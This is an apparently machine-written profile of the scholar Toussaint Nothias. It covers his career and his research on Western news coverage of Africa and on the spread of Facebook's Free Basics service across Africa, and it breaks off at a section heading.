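# Toussaint Nothias: career and research, from Western reporting on Africa to digital rights and technology power

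## Who is Toussaint Nothias, and where has he worked?

Toussaint Nothias is a communication scholar at New York University (NYU). He first tested the common complaint that Western newspapers portray Africa in bleak and stereotyped ways. In 2018 he began studying the expansion of American technology companies in Africa, Facebook most of all. Much of this later work concerns the Global South, the poorer and mostly formerly colonised countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific.

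Most of the public record of his career consists of short biographies that universities, funders and prize committees post about their own people. These are good evidence for his titles and fairly good evidence for dates, but weak evidence for the quality of his work, because such biographies aren't written to criticise.

### Leeds and Kenya

Nothias received his doctorate from the University of Leeds in 2015, having written his thesis under Chris Paterson and Giorgia Aiello. In *Beyond Afro-pessimism*, Nothias (2015) asked whether British and French newspapers and news magazines present Africa as one failing whole, which is roughly what critics mean by "Afro-pessimism". He read the coverage and interviewed foreign correspondents based in South Africa and Kenya. He later collaborated with Paterson. The Center for Intercultural Dialogue's *Toussaint Nothias Profile* lists a 2016 article they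 wrote together on how online global news represented China and the United States in Africa, and a chapter by Nothias in a book that Paterson co-edited the same year.

Before finishing his thesis, Nothias also worked for a research team at Oxford. The university's Programme in Comparative Media Law and Policy (PCMLP) listed him as a researcher on Media, Conflict and Democratisation (MeCoDEM), a European project on the media's role in political conflict in newer democracies. He studied the ethics and working practices of journalists in Kenya. The undated listing mentions a 2014 conference and describes him as a doctoral candidate, so it must date from 2014 or 2015. According to the Center for Intercultural Dialogue, his research with Kenyan journalists also covered how social media affected their reporting on elections, terrorism and the International Criminal Court's investigation in Kenya.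 By the end of his doctoral years, he had studied both foreign correspondents covering Kenya and Kenyan journalists reporting for local audiences.

### Eight years at Stanford, five of them at the Lab

Nothias spent eight years at Stanford University, according to the *Stanford Social Innovation Review* (SSIR). Stanford PACS's notice of his departure, *DCSL Research Director to Join NYU Faculty* (2023), gives five years because it counts only his time at the Digital Civil Society Lab, from 2018 to 2023. Counting back eight years from 2023 gives 2015, the year of his doctorate.

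Nothias spent at least part of the earlier years at Stanford's Center for African Studies. A June 2018 biography in *2018 Stuart Hall prize for co-authors*, an announcement by the International Association for Media and Communication Research (IAMCR), describes him as a lecturer at the Center who was due to start the Lab post in September. It does not give the date he began lecturing, so the lectureship may not cover the whole gap. He was later a faculty affiliate of the Center.

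In this period he also organised a workshop called "African Media Studies in the Digital Age". The Center for Intercultural Dialogue places it at Stanford in 2017. IAMCR describes an event of the same name as a pre-conference of the International Communication Association, a smaller meeting attached to the association's annual conference. These are almost certainly the same event. He was also a co-investigator on "Contested discourses of Africa Rising", a project with British Academy funding.

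### What the Lab does, and what he did there

The Digital Civil Society Lab is part of the Stanford Center on Philanthropy and Civil Society (PACS). It supports postdoctoral researchers and "practitioner fellows", who come from jobs outside the university. It also teaches a seminar, runs events and publishes reports.

The lab's name refers to digital civil society. Civil society is the space between the market and the state, where people organise through charities, unions, congregations and campaign groups. Digital civil society is the part of that space made up of two sorts of group. Some defend digital rights, such as privacy, free expression and access to information online. Others depend on digital tools for their work, though they may have no interest in technology policy. The term therefore covers both a team of lawyers that sues a government for shutting down the internet and a food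 bank that keeps its volunteers' details in an online spreadsheet and reaches them on WhatsApp. The food bank has a problem if the company behind WhatsApp changes its terms or the spreadsheet leaks. This helps explain why a centre for the study of philanthropy would have a technology lab.

Nothias arrived as a postdoctoral fellow with a project titled "Free Basics and the African Digital Civil Society". Free Basics is Facebook's service that lets mobile users visit a small set of websites without data charges. He proposed to study its effects on local media and civil society groups in several African countries. That project grew into his best-known article, "Access Granted", and later into a book.

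He then moved into running the Lab's research, though his exact title and start date are a little unclear. The Social Science Research Council's *Toussaint Nothias*, a profile from about spring 2022, lists him as associate director of research. So does Stanford Global Studies' *Race and the Geopolitics of Technology*, the notice for a public conversation he held with the scholar Seyram Avle. The 2023 departure notice uses "research director" in its headline and "associate director of research" in its text. Stanford PACS's *Toussaint Nothias*, the profile still on the centre's site, repeats nearly the same text but uses "research director" throughout. He may have been promoted late in his time there, or the Lab may have used both titles for one job. His rank as a scholar did rise, from research scholar in the 2022 profile to senior research scholar by the time he left.

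Nothias mentored three cohorts of postdoctoral fellows. He also set up what Stanford PACS calls a collaborative process for designing and teaching the Digital Civil Society seminar, which drew students from a range of disciplines. The centre calls the class "tremendously popular" but gives no enrolment figures. He helped run the Lab's speaker series and conference, as well as workshops on the digital divide, zero-rating and how to study technology companies independently of the industry. Zero-rating, on which Free Basics relies, is the practice of not counting chosen services against a user's data allowance.

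In 2021 he led the Lab's strategic planning. The plan put the emphasis on academics working together with civil society groups, on mixing disciplines and on looking beyond the United States. Stanford PACS credits it with a run of publications:

- a report on digital surveillance and the pandemic
- a report on decolonizing data, with translations into Spanish and Kiswahili
- an edited collection, *Decoding Digital Democracy in Africa*
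- an article on nonprofits and digital public policy
- several resources by the practitioner fellows, among them a zine on the social implications of DNA, a reading list on internet infrastructure and a Kiswahili lexicon of keywords in technology and digital rights

The notice describes these works only as results of the programmes Nothias led, and it does not identify who wrote the two reports. Practitioner fellows, whom Stanford PACS does not name either, made the lexicon and should have the credit for it. Tens of millions of people in East Africa use Kiswahili as a working language, and a digital rights campaigner there who has no settled word for, say, "surveillance" or "data protection" has to explain the idea in English or invent a term. Nothias shaped a research programme in which a lexicon counted as an output.

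Nothias and his colleague Lucy Bernholz received a grant from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI to develop a book on AI and freedom of assembly. Stanford University Press published it in 2025 as *AI and Assembly*.

In the spring of 2022, while still at the Lab, Nothias was a visiting fellow in the media and communications department at the London School of Economics. That year he was also an external evaluator for the Social Science Research Council's Just Tech Fellowship.

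### New York, and back to Stanford as a fellow

Nothias joined NYU in autumn 2023 as clinical associate professor in XE: Experimental Humanities & Social Engagement, an interdisciplinary programme. American universities use "clinical" for full-time posts off the tenure track, usually with a good deal of teaching. According to SSIR, he is also XE's associate director and director of graduate studies. He is affiliated with the Department of Media, Culture, and Communication at NYU Steinhardt, whose *Faculty* list places him among the affiliates, not the full-time staff.

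His courses deal with technology, journalism and civil society. In NYU's *Digital Power Dynamics*, an article by Mythili Sampathkumar based on his answers to questions, he describes inviting former delivery drivers and content moderators (who review posts and remove those that break a platform's rules) to speak to his students. He thinks the students gained something from these visits that they don't get from academic articles. The visits are consistent with his earlier work at Stanford, where academics and practitioners worked in the same programme.

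The article also mentions an edit-a-thon that he hosted in January 2025 with Wikimedia Rwanda, the local group in the Wikipedia movement, and students from "NYU AD" (NYU Abu Dhabi). At an edit-a-thon, people meet to write and improve Wikipedia articles, often on subjects that the encyclopedia covers thinly. The event appears only in a photo caption, which suggests how he likes to teach but doesn't include how many people came or which articles they edited, so its effect on Wikipedia is unknown.

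His most recent appointment took him back to California, to the Center for Advanced Study in the Behavioral Sciences (CASBS), a residential institute at Stanford where scholars spend a year on a project of their own. According to his CASBS profile, *Toussaint Nothias*, he is using the time there to finish the book, based on seven years of research, about Facebook's efforts to expand internet access.

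The profile is undated, but Nothias is most likely at CASBS now, for 2026–27, on leave from a post at NYU that he still holds. He was not a fellow in 2025–26, since Social Science Space's *CASBS Welcomes 2025-26 Cohort of Fellows* (2025) gives the full list for that year without his name. The following year fits well. CASBS (2026) announced that the 2026–27 fellows would arrive in early September 2026 and that their biographies would go up in August. Seven years of research, counted from the start of the Free Basics project in 2018, also comes to about 2025, when he would have been preparing an application. A 2024–25 fellowship is hard to rule out on this evidence alone, though he was busy with NYU students in January 2025.

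### Prizes

Nothias and David Cheruiyot, then a doctoral candidate at Karlstad University in Sweden, won IAMCR's Stuart Hall Prize in 2018 for "A 'Hotbed' of Digital Empowerment?", a paper on Kenyans who used Twitter to criticise CNN's coverage of their country. IAMCR set up the prize in 2014 in memory of Hall, who helped found cultural studies in Britain. It goes to one conference paper, which must combine new theory with the kind of critical engagement Hall practised.

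The five judges liked the paper for different reasons. Graham Murdock of Loughborough University praised its methods and its attention to ideology and power. Garry Whannel of the University of Bedfordshire called it "a story of the subaltern fighting back", using the postcolonial term for people whom the powerful leave without a voice. His compliment is slightly odd because, according to the abstract, the campaign mostly amplified well-connected people in Nairobi and should not be read as a simple tale of empowerment. Sandra Ristovska of the University of Colorado singled out that point.

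Nothias and Cheruiyot (2019) report that they presented drafts of the paper in Edinburgh, Basel and Chicago during 2017 and submitted it to the *International Journal of Communication* in February 2018, four months before the award.

CASBS also credits Nothias with the International Communication Association's award for Outstanding Article of the Year, but doesn't give the year or the article's title. The article may be "Access Granted", since Stanford PACS says it led *The Guardian*, *Wired*, *The New York Times* and others to cite or quote him, but this is only a guess.

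### From news coverage to platforms

Nothias's research moved gradually from newspaper coverage of Africa to Facebook, rather than changing abruptly in September 2018. Twitter, where audiences answered a broadcaster back, was already central to the research paper on Kenya in 2017. The Center for Intercultural Dialogue's profile of him, which dates from his postdoctoral years, lists six selected publications, all about the image of Africa or Kenya in the media. At that point he was still developing a software tool to scan news reports for stereotypes while working on the Free Basics project.

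By 2022, the Social Science Research Council described two parallel streams in Nothias's research, one on media stereotypes of Africa and one on digital technology and advocacy. Both reflected an interest in the legacy of colonial power, which the profile traces through news images, journalists' habits, associations and digital networks. His 2018 prize biography mentions the same interest, but only in relation to journalism. The latest description of his subject, in his CASBS profile, is "platform power, media and global inequalities", which no longer names Africa.

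## What did his research find about Western reporting on Africa?

In his doctoral thesis, Nothias tested three familiar complaints about Western coverage of Africa and found that none was accurate as usually stated. Journalists seldom wrote of "darkness" and "tribes", did not always treat Africa as one country, and quoted Africans at least as often as Westerners. He did find bias, but in less obvious features of the coverage, such as the verbs that introduce quotations.

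### What counts as Afro-pessimism

People often use "Afro-pessimism" to mean bad news about Africa. Nothias (2012), in *Definition and scope of Afro-pessimism*, asked whether a report of a civil war or an undemocratic election really deserves the label. He wanted a definition that would also let a researcher say when an article is free of Afro-pessimism. The version in the thesis has five components:

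- Homogenisation treats Africa as one place. In January 2010 separatists attacked Togo's football team in Angola, and foreign journalists asked whether the World Cup in South Africa would be safe. The chief organiser, Danny Jordaan, replied that nobody would question a World Cup in Germany because of a war in Kosovo.
- Racialisation attaches racial meanings to the continent, so that "African" comes to mean black. Nothias points out that journalists filed the uprisings in Tunisia and Libya under "Arab Spring", though both countries are in Africa. Phrases like "black-on-black violence" are a clearer case.
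- Selectivity keeps to a narrow range of subjects, explanations and speakers. He cites a study of the *New York Times* during the Rwandan genocide, which found that the paper stressed "tribal" conflict and played down French support for the regime.
- A ranking framework measures Africa's progress by Western standards. In 2008 a *Le Monde* editorial noted that the UN placed Guinea 160th out of 177 countries for living standards.
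- Prediction projects a bleak future. *The Economist* did this on its cover in 2000 with the words "The hopeless continent".

All news is selective, as he concedes, so that component means little without the others.

### 282 articles about fifty years of independence

Nothias thought earlier researchers' findings partly reflected the topics they chose. Many had studied the Ethiopian famine, the Rwandan genocide or the war in Darfur, and six countries accounted for 55% of the studies. He wanted an event that was neither good nor bad news in itself, so he picked the 50th anniversaries of independence. Between 1957 and 1962, 24 African countries became independent, 15 of them from France, so the choice also brought in French-speaking countries that researchers had mostly ignored.

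He searched four French newspapers (*Le Monde*, *La Croix*, *Le Figaro* and *Les Échos*) and four British ones (the *Guardian*, *Times*, *Telegraph* and *Financial Times*) for articles from 2007 to 2012 that mentioned the celebrations. He found 282 and coded them by hand. He then read them more closely using critical discourse analysis, the study of how words and images express or sustain power. Critics of the method complain that its users infer journalists' intentions from the text without asking them. Nothias addressed this by interviewing correspondents and showing some of them their own articles.

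Nothias found the least support for the criticism that Western reporting describes Africa in a colonial vocabulary of "darkness" and "tribalism". Only 8% of articles used the vocabulary of tribalism, even though his count included the ordinary word "ethnic", and 6% used words like "dark", "gloomily" or "bleak". The criticism that coverage is gloomy had more support. Words for social and political instability appeared in 55% of articles, violence and death in 49%, corruption in 38% and poverty in 34%. Words for progress and achievement came fifth, at 21%.

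It is harder to tell whether the papers treated Africa as one country. Nearly three-quarters of the articles (the thesis gives both 72% and 73%) referred somewhere to "Africa", "African" or "the continent", but such references may be harmless. Nothias therefore looked for conflation, where a writer makes one country stand for the rest. He found it in 47% of articles, more often in the French papers (59%) than in the British ones (32%). The *Times*, for example, called Ghana "in many ways the tale of modern Africa". A *Le Monde* interviewer asked whether Guinea's president had behaved like Robert Mugabe of Zimbabwe, the interviewee agreed, and the paper used the headline "The Mugabe of francophone Africa".

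A third of the articles were about Africa as a whole. Nothias excludes these, finds conflation in 20% of the rest, and concludes that it was a real but not systematic feature of the coverage. This reading is generous because "systematic" is a strict standard, and few critics would require conflation in every article before objecting to it. But about 17 countries marked 50 years of independence in 2010 alone, which gave journalists a reason to write about "Africa", so the 47% figure may be too high for ordinary news.

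The thesis has no matching sample for another continent. Its closest comparison is a count by the data journalist Nicolas Kayser-Bril, who found 8,601 *Guardian* articles since January 2012 that mentioned Africa without naming a country, compared with 2,783 for Asia.

The third complaint, about Western voices, was wrong for the British papers, where Africans made up 61% of the people quoted and Westerners 32%. In the French papers, each group made up 48%. But 45% of the Africans were politicians, and of the 19 people he coded as experts, a category separate from academics, 17 were Western and one was African.

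He then looked at the verbs used to introduce speakers. "Say" is neutral. Assertive verbs such as "explain" present the speaker as reliable and balanced, while expressive verbs such as "complain" or "claim" make the speaker sound emotional or defensive. The figures below are shares of all the verbs that introduced each group.

| Type of verb | French papers, African speakers | French papers, Western speakers | British papers, African speakers | British papers, Western speakers |
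|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 14% | 17% | 72% | 60% |
| Assertive | 22% | 58% | 5% | 23% |
| Expressive | 40% | 11% | 13% | 7% |

This is probably his best finding, because it compares speakers in the same papers on the same subject. But the British gap rests on only eight assertive verbs for Africans and 24 for Westerners. Occupation may also explain part of the difference. In the French papers, 26 of the 111 Westerners were academics or experts, against 9 of the 111 Africans, and reporters would naturally write that a professor "explains" and a president under fire "claims". His tables don't separate the effects of occupation and origin. Even so, journalists chose whom to ask for explanations. One East Africa correspondent told him that coverage of South Sudan's independence would use a white man as the voice of authority and a local man under a tree for colour.

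The only two editorials in the collection, both from *Le Monde*, contained all five components of Afro-pessimism. One, on the Democratic Republic of Congo, had "heart of darkness" in its headline. In the other articles, Nothias found a broader story of failure, in which celebrations went wrong, cost too much for a poor country, or hardly took place. He sees criticism of corrupt governments as part of the press's job, but objects that it crowded out the colonial history the anniversaries were meant to mark. Only 10 of the 154 French articles mentioned *Françafrique*, the network through which France kept its influence over former colonies. This part of the thesis relies more on interpretation than on counting, and he accepts that journalists tend to write about the present when they cover any commemoration.

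### Afro-optimism on magazine covers

In December 2011 *The Economist* followed its "hopeless continent" cover with one titled "Africa rising", which showed a child in the savannah flying a kite shaped like Africa. Nothias monitored the main British and French news magazines from then until January 2015. He found ten covers about the continent and added one from the American magazine *Time*. He concludes that none was Afro-pessimist, although he says elsewhere that one used an Afro-pessimist image to overturn it inside the magazine.

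He calls the new style Afro-optimism and attributes it to three causes. First, journalists had heard the criticism and wanted to respond. David Smith, the *Guardian*'s Africa correspondent, said that editors now asked for stories about fashion shows in Lagos. Second, good news made commercial sense. The French weekly *Le Point* published its first Africa issue in August, when sales are usually low, and sold slightly more copies than average. *Le Point* and *Le Monde* later timed special issues to the launch of websites for French-speaking readers in Africa. Third, the financial world had become more optimistic about Africa. Reports from the consultancy McKinsey in 2010 and the African Development Bank in 2011 had encouraged investors to think better of the continent.

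The evidence for the first two comes from people in the trade, in interviews or in their own editorials. The evidence for the third is mostly timing. Nothias writes of a "discursive trickling down" from financiers to newsrooms, but he doesn't trace any cover to a particular report. Influence also ran the other way, since the accountancy firm Ernst & Young cited *The Economist*'s change of covers in 2013 as confirmation of an exciting shift in Africa's market potential.

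In his view, Afro-optimism repeats Afro-pessimism but predicts a good future instead of a bad one. The designers still used acacia trees and a borderless map to present Africa as one place, and the magazines still ranked it, now by economic growth. This is a good point, but it raises a problem for his definition of Afro-pessimism. If four of the five components fit optimistic coverage equally well, they describe a habit of generalising about Africa, and only the fifth, prediction, has much to do with pessimism.

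In his 2012 paper, Nothias raised a similar question about reports on China in Africa. He cited research that found British broadsheets emphasized African weakness and Chinese ruthlessness and portrayed the West as a trustee. He returned to the subject in a 2016 article with Chris Paterson.

### What correspondents know, and what stops them

Nothias interviewed 19 journalists, most of them in Johannesburg and Nairobi in October and November 2013. He first approached journalists who had written the articles in his collection, then others at the same outlets, and finally correspondents for other Western media, some of whom he met through earlier interviewees. Thirteen worked for titles in his study. The interviews averaged 88 minutes. Some people declined or never replied, and several who agreed liked his approach, so the group probably leans towards journalists who already cared about the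 question.

When Nothias asked correspondents directly about Afro-pessimism, they were defensive. One replied, "Is that a type of hairstyle?" Some condemned it but said it had nothing to do with their own work. Others said that Africa's troubles were real, or that news is gloomy everywhere. Correspondents in Nairobi were more defensive than those in South Africa, which Nothias attributes to recent events. In South Africa, the main dispute had been over the 2010 World Cup, and critics mostly blamed tabloids and visiting sports reporters.

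In March 2012, Kenyans on Twitter mocked a CNN report titled "Violence in Kenya" under the hashtag #SomeoneTellCNN, and CNN apologised and removed it. Around the 2013 election the mockery turned nastier, and one correspondent told Nothias of threats of deportation. Uhuru Kenyatta and William Ruto, who both faced charges at the International Criminal Court, were appealing to anti-colonial feeling in their campaign. Attacks on foreign journalists suited them, and even fair complaints about Western media could be useful to them. In a later prize-winning paper, Nothias and David Cheruiyot were also wary of celebrating the Twitter campaign.

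The same journalists were much franker when he asked how stories get made. Most correspondents don't write their headlines or choose the photographs. One had written about diabetes among middle-class Kenyans, and his editors illustrated the piece with pictures of children in a refugee camp. Another wrote about a white family who spent a month in a South African township on a local budget, and the paper gave it a headline something like "Whites who live like blacks". Smith was responsible for about 48 countries and admitted that he had written about places he had never visited. A freelancer who needs the $600 will find it hard to refuse an editor who wants to turn a story about drinking in Kenya into one about drinking in Africa.

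In a 2020 article, Nothias called this awareness "postcolonial reflexivity". The thesis already contains the main argument, that correspondents know the criticism well, agree with much of it, and cope with it individually. Some now ask to see their headlines before publication. One took quick television work, at about €150 a minute, to pay for slower reporting he thought worthwhile. None of this changes what editors commission or what they believe readers at home will buy.

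The account is persuasive, but it comes from people with an interest in blaming head office, as Nothias notes, and he interviewed no foreign-desk editors. The journalists' descriptions of their own habits also don't always match what the newspapers published. Aislinn Laing of the *Telegraph* said she resisted any reference to Africa as a whole, yet 74% of the British articles in his collection contained one. Many of those articles were by other people, including writers outside the news pages.

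### A harsher verdict on eastern Congo

Nothias (2025) wrote much more angrily in *How not to report on Eastern Congo*, published on the website Africa Is a Country on 19 March 2025. He called most coverage of the war there inaccurate, badly contextualised and "dangerously stereotypical". The M23, a Rwandan-backed armed group, had captured the city of Goma in January.

He gives four examples:

- Many outlets described a Rwandan invasion, although the M23's members are Congolese and the group says that it defends Congo's Tutsi minority.
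- Al Jazeera reported that these Tutsis had fled to Congo during the 1994 genocide in Rwanda. Nothias replies that they were already there, and that those who fled in 1994 were the soldiers and militiamen who had carried out the genocide.
- The *New York Times* named minerals as the rebels' real motive. In a video it showed a UN report as evidence, but the highlighted lines concerned militias on the opposing side.
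- An Associated Press headline placed "Rwanda-backed rebels" beside UN reports of executions and rapes. The UN had attributed the sexual violence to the Congolese army and its allies, though it did hold the M23 responsible for 12 executions.

The *New York Times* and Associated Press examples are the strongest, because a reader can check them against the UN documents. Verweijen and Vogel (2025) also support the complaint about minerals. In *Why conflict mineral narratives don't explain the M23 rebellion in DR Congo*, they say that most reporting wrongly presented the war as purely a grab for resources. His correction of Al Jazeera is itself too simple, since many Hutu civilians also fled to Congo. The complaint about "invasion" is the most open to dispute. He accepts that Rwanda supports the M23 but says far more about the foreign soldiers and mercenaries on the Congolese government's side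 than about what Rwanda's support consists of.

He blames the same causes as in his thesis: tight budgets, reliance on news agencies, and reporters who have to cover far too large an area. (The *New York Times* had given the story to its West Africa bureau chief.) But his verdict on the coverage as a whole goes well beyond his earlier evidence. For the thesis, he gathered every article he could find on a subject he had chosen because it was not a crisis. Here he picked four "egregious" reports about a war, one of them from a Qatari network. These reports can't show that most of the coverage was bad. Newspapers may well handle a jubilee more fairly than a fast-moving war, but to show that, he would need the kind of count he made in the thesis.

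Nothias recommends, among other remedies, that news organisations set up teams to check their coverage for stereotypes. He and Zineb Oulmakki had started a similar project in 2017, the Africa Stereotype Scanner, which is the software he was still developing at Stanford. The site's short biography of Nothias still calls it experimental. His own results suggest that stereotypes are hard for software to detect. A program that searched the 282 anniversary articles for "tribal" and "darkness" would have flagged few of them. It would have needed to know which speakers were African to notice the verbs, and it would have missed the mix-up over the UN report.

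University of Cape Town researchers assessed more than 1,000 online articles from 20 influential news providers over six months, according to the university's *UCT launches Global Media Index for Africa* (2024). They scored the number of countries covered, the variety of sources and topics, and the depth of the reporting, which included context and the avoidance of stereotypes. The *Guardian* came first with 63%, ahead of the news agencies AFP (61%) and Reuters (60%). The *New York Times* (51%), the *Wall Street Journal* (48%) and the *Washington Post* (47%) came last. Most outlets did well on depth, so they must have lost marks mainly on their range of countries, sources and topics.

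The index helps because the thesis covers only one news event, eight upmarket newspapers and two countries, plus a handful of magazine covers. The thesis leaves out tabloids such as the *Daily Star*, which warned England fans of a "machete race war" before the 2010 World Cup. The index covers ordinary news from more outlets, about a decade later. Its scores aren't comparable with Nothias's percentages, but both suggest that narrow coverage is a bigger problem than crude stereotypes. The scores fit the Congo article less well. The *New York Times* does score poorly, but the news agencies, which Nothias blames for fixing a single version of a story early on, ranked second and third.

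## How did Facebook's free internet service spread across Africa?

Free Basics spread through deals between Facebook and African mobile operators, most often Airtel, and it met little organised opposition. In *Access granted*, Nothias (2020) counted 32 African countries where the service had been available at some point by July 2019. He wrote the paper partly to correct a common belief that the project had ended when India banned it in February 2016.

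### A free sample of the internet

Most Africans who go online do so on a phone, and mobile data is expensive relative to their income. In 2020, one gigabyte cost 5.8% of the average monthly income across Africa and 24% in the Central African Republic, compared with 0.7% in the United States, according to Alliance for Affordable Internet figures cited in *The visual features of Facebook's "free" access* (Nothias, 2022).

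Zero-rating removes that cost for chosen services. A customer with no data left can still open Free Basics and read a text version of Facebook, health advice or job listings, but has to pay to follow a link to any site outside Free Basics. The mobile operator pays for the free traffic. In 2014 Mark Zuckerberg told operators that people who tried the internet would soon pay for more of it, and his interviewer on stage called the service a "gateway drug". Facebook gained new users. According to campaigners at Global Voices, it could also collect data on everything people did within Free Basics, even if they hadn't logged in to Facebook.

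Nothias compares Free Basics with Nestlé's free samples of infant formula in the 1970s, an analogy he takes from Mark Graham. The analogy fits the sales method well, but mothers who used the samples began to produce less milk, while people who try Free Basics don't lose other ways of getting online. Nothias offers the addictive design of social media as the equivalent of the reduced milk supply, which is a looser match.

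Zero-rating conflicts with net neutrality, the principle that internet providers treat all traffic equally. If one job site is free to visit and its rival uses paid data, the free one has an advantage unrelated to quality. Most supporters of net neutrality therefore reject zero-rating, though some legal scholars argue that it can widen users' choice under certain conditions.

### From Facebook Zero to the Indian ban

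Facebook's first attempt, in 2010, was Facebook Zero, a text-only version of its site that 50 operators in 45 countries offered without data charges. Facebook openly presented it as a business project. In August 2013 the company launched Internet.org, which it presented as a moral cause. In a paper, Zuckerberg asked whether connectivity is a human right and wrote that serving the next few billion people might not be profitable "for a very long time, if ever".

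Nothias sees Internet.org as a continuation of Facebook Zero, and the similarities between the two products support this view. Both gave phone users text content for free and introduced Facebook to people who were new to the web. Facebook was also competing with Google, which was testing internet balloons when Facebook began working on drones. The Internet.org app started in Zambia in July 2014, on Airtel's network, with 13 services that included Google, Wikipedia and a maternal health site sponsored by Johnson & Johnson. Tanzania, Kenya and Ghana followed within six months.

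India was a much bigger potential market, with about a billion people offline. Save the Internet, a loose group of software developers, journalists and technology lawyers, campaigned against the app there for a year. They objected that Facebook chose which sites were free, and that ".org" made a business venture sound like a charity. In response, Facebook opened the platform to any site that met its technical rules and changed the name to Free Basics. It also prompted Indian users to send the telecoms regulator a pre-written email of support.

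This didn't work. In February 2016 the regulator barred operators from charging different rates for different data services. They could therefore no longer exempt favoured sites from normal charges (Meyer, 2016, *Facebook’s Free Basics Service Just Became Illegal In India*).

### Counting countries through a VPN

Facebook's own list was a poor guide to what happened next. In July 2019 the Internet.org page named 65 countries, 30 of them in Africa, but the site had been dormant for years. Nothias checked the list with a virtual private network (VPN), which routes a connection through a server in another country so that websites treat the visitor as being there. He worked through nearly every country on the continent:

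1. He connected to a VPN server in the country.
2. He opened the Free Basics landing page. Where the service was available, the page showed a notice to that effect and the names of the partner operators. Elsewhere, the address redirected him to Facebook's general site on connectivity.
3. He compared the result with Facebook's list.

His VPN had no servers in Seychelles or South Sudan, so he relied on operators' websites there.

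The service had ended in Congo, Morocco and Chad, three of the 30 listed countries, but was running in Botswana, which was missing from Facebook's list. Free Basics was therefore available in 28 countries in July 2019. The total of 32 also includes the three countries where it had ended and Egypt. Fortune (2015) reported that the Egyptian authorities shut it down on 30 December 2015. Facebook had reportedly refused to let the Egyptian government spy on users.

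Facebook or an operator had announced the service in four more countries but, according to Nothias, never launched it. One was Zimbabwe, where the news site The Outline reported that Facebook was running tests in mid-2016, so the total depends a little on whether tests count as a launch.

Nothias told NYU that the monitoring took months, and that Facebook could have supplied the same information in minutes. He corrected the list of countries and found operators missing from Facebook's page, including Safaricom in Kenya and MTN in Nigeria, Rwanda and South Africa. But the landing page also belongs to Facebook, so the check is less independent than he suggests. He couldn't use it to confirm that someone in Botswana with a local SIM card got free data.

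He also counted news stories about Free Basics and Internet.org from mid-2013 to mid-2019, using Media Cloud, a database that covered about 1,500 English-language sources. India was the main subject of 1,529 stories (62%), the United States of 378 (15%) and Nigeria of 120 (5%). Most of the coverage appeared between March 2015 and the ban, and Google searches peaked at the same times. This pattern explains why people outside Africa thought the project was over. The counts are weaker evidence about debate inside Africa, because the database left out the French-language press, and Free Basics ran in French-speaking countries such as Ivory Coast and Madagascar. Nothias had taken care to include such countries in his thesis.

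### Why was there so little opposition?

Nothias gives two linked reasons for the quiet spread: Facebook changed its approach, and African digital rights activists had more urgent problems.

In November 2015, during the Indian dispute, Facebook and a South African non-profit, the Praekelt Foundation, set up a scheme to help 100 organisations build versions of their sites for Free Basics, including the UN refugee agency, the fact-checkers Africa Check and the investigative reporters at amaBhungane. Zuckerberg met developers and start-up founders in Lagos and Nairobi in 2016. After that, Facebook stopped promoting Internet.org, whose site carried no press releases after 2017. It invested instead in Wi-Fi hotspots and fibre-optic cable, which attracted less criticism. In February 2019 it worked on an internet safety campaign with more than 20 African civil society groups, including Paradigm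 Initiative, a Nigerian digital rights group of the kind that might have led a protest.

Activists, meanwhile, were occupied with their own governments' digital policies. States restricted internet access during about a third of elections in sub-Saharan Africa between 2014 and 2016. By early 2018, only 22 African countries had a data protection or privacy framework, while 43 required operators to record the identity of every SIM card buyer. In early 2016, the Ugandan entrepreneur Sherifah Tumusiime planned to blog about the dangers of Free Basics, but wrote instead about the government's blocking of social media on election day.

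Both reasons are plausible, but the timing is a problem for the first. Free Basics was already available in 21 African countries by September 2016, according to *Beyond Free Basics* (Willems, 2016). Facebook's silence and its 2019 partnerships came later, so they may help explain why nobody revived the issue, but they can't explain why so few people objected at the start. The Praekelt scheme was early enough to have had an effect, but Nothias doesn't show that any group kept quiet because it had taken part.

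On the second reason, the threats from governments are well documented, but the evidence that they drew activists' attention away from Free Basics is thin and consists mostly of Tumusiime's post. The project's web page, the Digital Civil Society Lab's *Free Basics and the African Digital Civil Society*, mentions informal interviews with African activists, but the article neither quotes them nor lists them among its sources. That's a pity, since the long interviews with correspondents were among the best parts of Nothias's thesis. Activists could also treat government threats and Free Basics as one subject. In November 2016, the Ugandan group Unwanted Witness posted an article titled *Facebook's Free Basics Is an African Dictator's Dream*.

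It is also unclear whether the spread of Free Basics in Africa needs an explanation specific to the continent. By Facebook's count, 35 of the 65 countries with Free Basics were outside Africa, and Nothias says that quiet expansion was the norm and India the exception. If so, India may be the case that needs explaining, since campaigners there had a regulator that asked for public comments and a ruling party that saw technology as the country's future. Comparing African countries with, say, the Philippines or Peru would show whether the African explanation is needed.

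Some African experts also thought zero-rating was acceptable. In *Much ado about nothing*, written for the think tank Research ICT Africa, Gillwald, Chair and colleagues (2016) assessed Ghana, Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa and drew on prices from 50 countries. They argued that free services could bring in first-time users and people short of money. An offer from a smaller operator could also increase competition, and they thought regulators shouldn't ban offers that did so.

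Nothias reports this fairly and adds that Free Basics roughly met the condition, because Airtel was seldom the dominant operator in its African markets. But Willems describes Airtel as the largest operator in Zambia, where the service began, and Nothias's own VPN check also turned up Safaricom, which dominates the Kenyan market. The think tank's argument therefore fits the spread of Free Basics less well than Nothias suggests.

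### Did people use it?

Free Basics was available in 32 countries, but that figure doesn't measure how many people used it. Willems, a media scholar at the London School of Economics, found little enthusiasm when she interviewed mobile internet users in Zambia. Some said that using the app showed your friends that "you are broke". Others disliked seeing comments about a photo they couldn't see. She also cites a survey in eight countries in Africa, Asia and Latin America, in which under 4% of respondents used zero-rated services. ITWeb Africa's *Zero rating not an on-ramp to the internet* reported that few respondents in research by Mozilla and Research ICT Africa used or depended on zero-rated data.

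Willems thought cheap paid bundles mattered more than Free Basics. Airtel in Zambia sold a day's access to Facebook for 2 kwacha (about £0.15), or to Facebook, WhatsApp and Twitter for 4 kwacha. People with irregular incomes could buy a day at a time. These bundles also favoured Facebook over the rest of the web, and a campaign against Free Basics alone would not have affected them.

South Africa is a partial counterexample. *Instagram joins SA's zero-rated revolution* (Mogotlane, 2026) recounts that operators there began zero-rating Facebook itself in 2015, and that by 2018 poorer South Africans were as likely to use it as richer ones. Researchers attributed this to zero-rating together with Facebook Lite, an app that uses less data, without separating the effects of the two.

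Facebook claimed that Internet.org had connected 19 million people by early 2016, as the Indian trade site afaqs reported, and almost 100 million by 2018. But these figures are worldwide, and without a breakdown by country they can't show how much Free Basics contributed to Facebook's growth in Africa.

### What free access does to news

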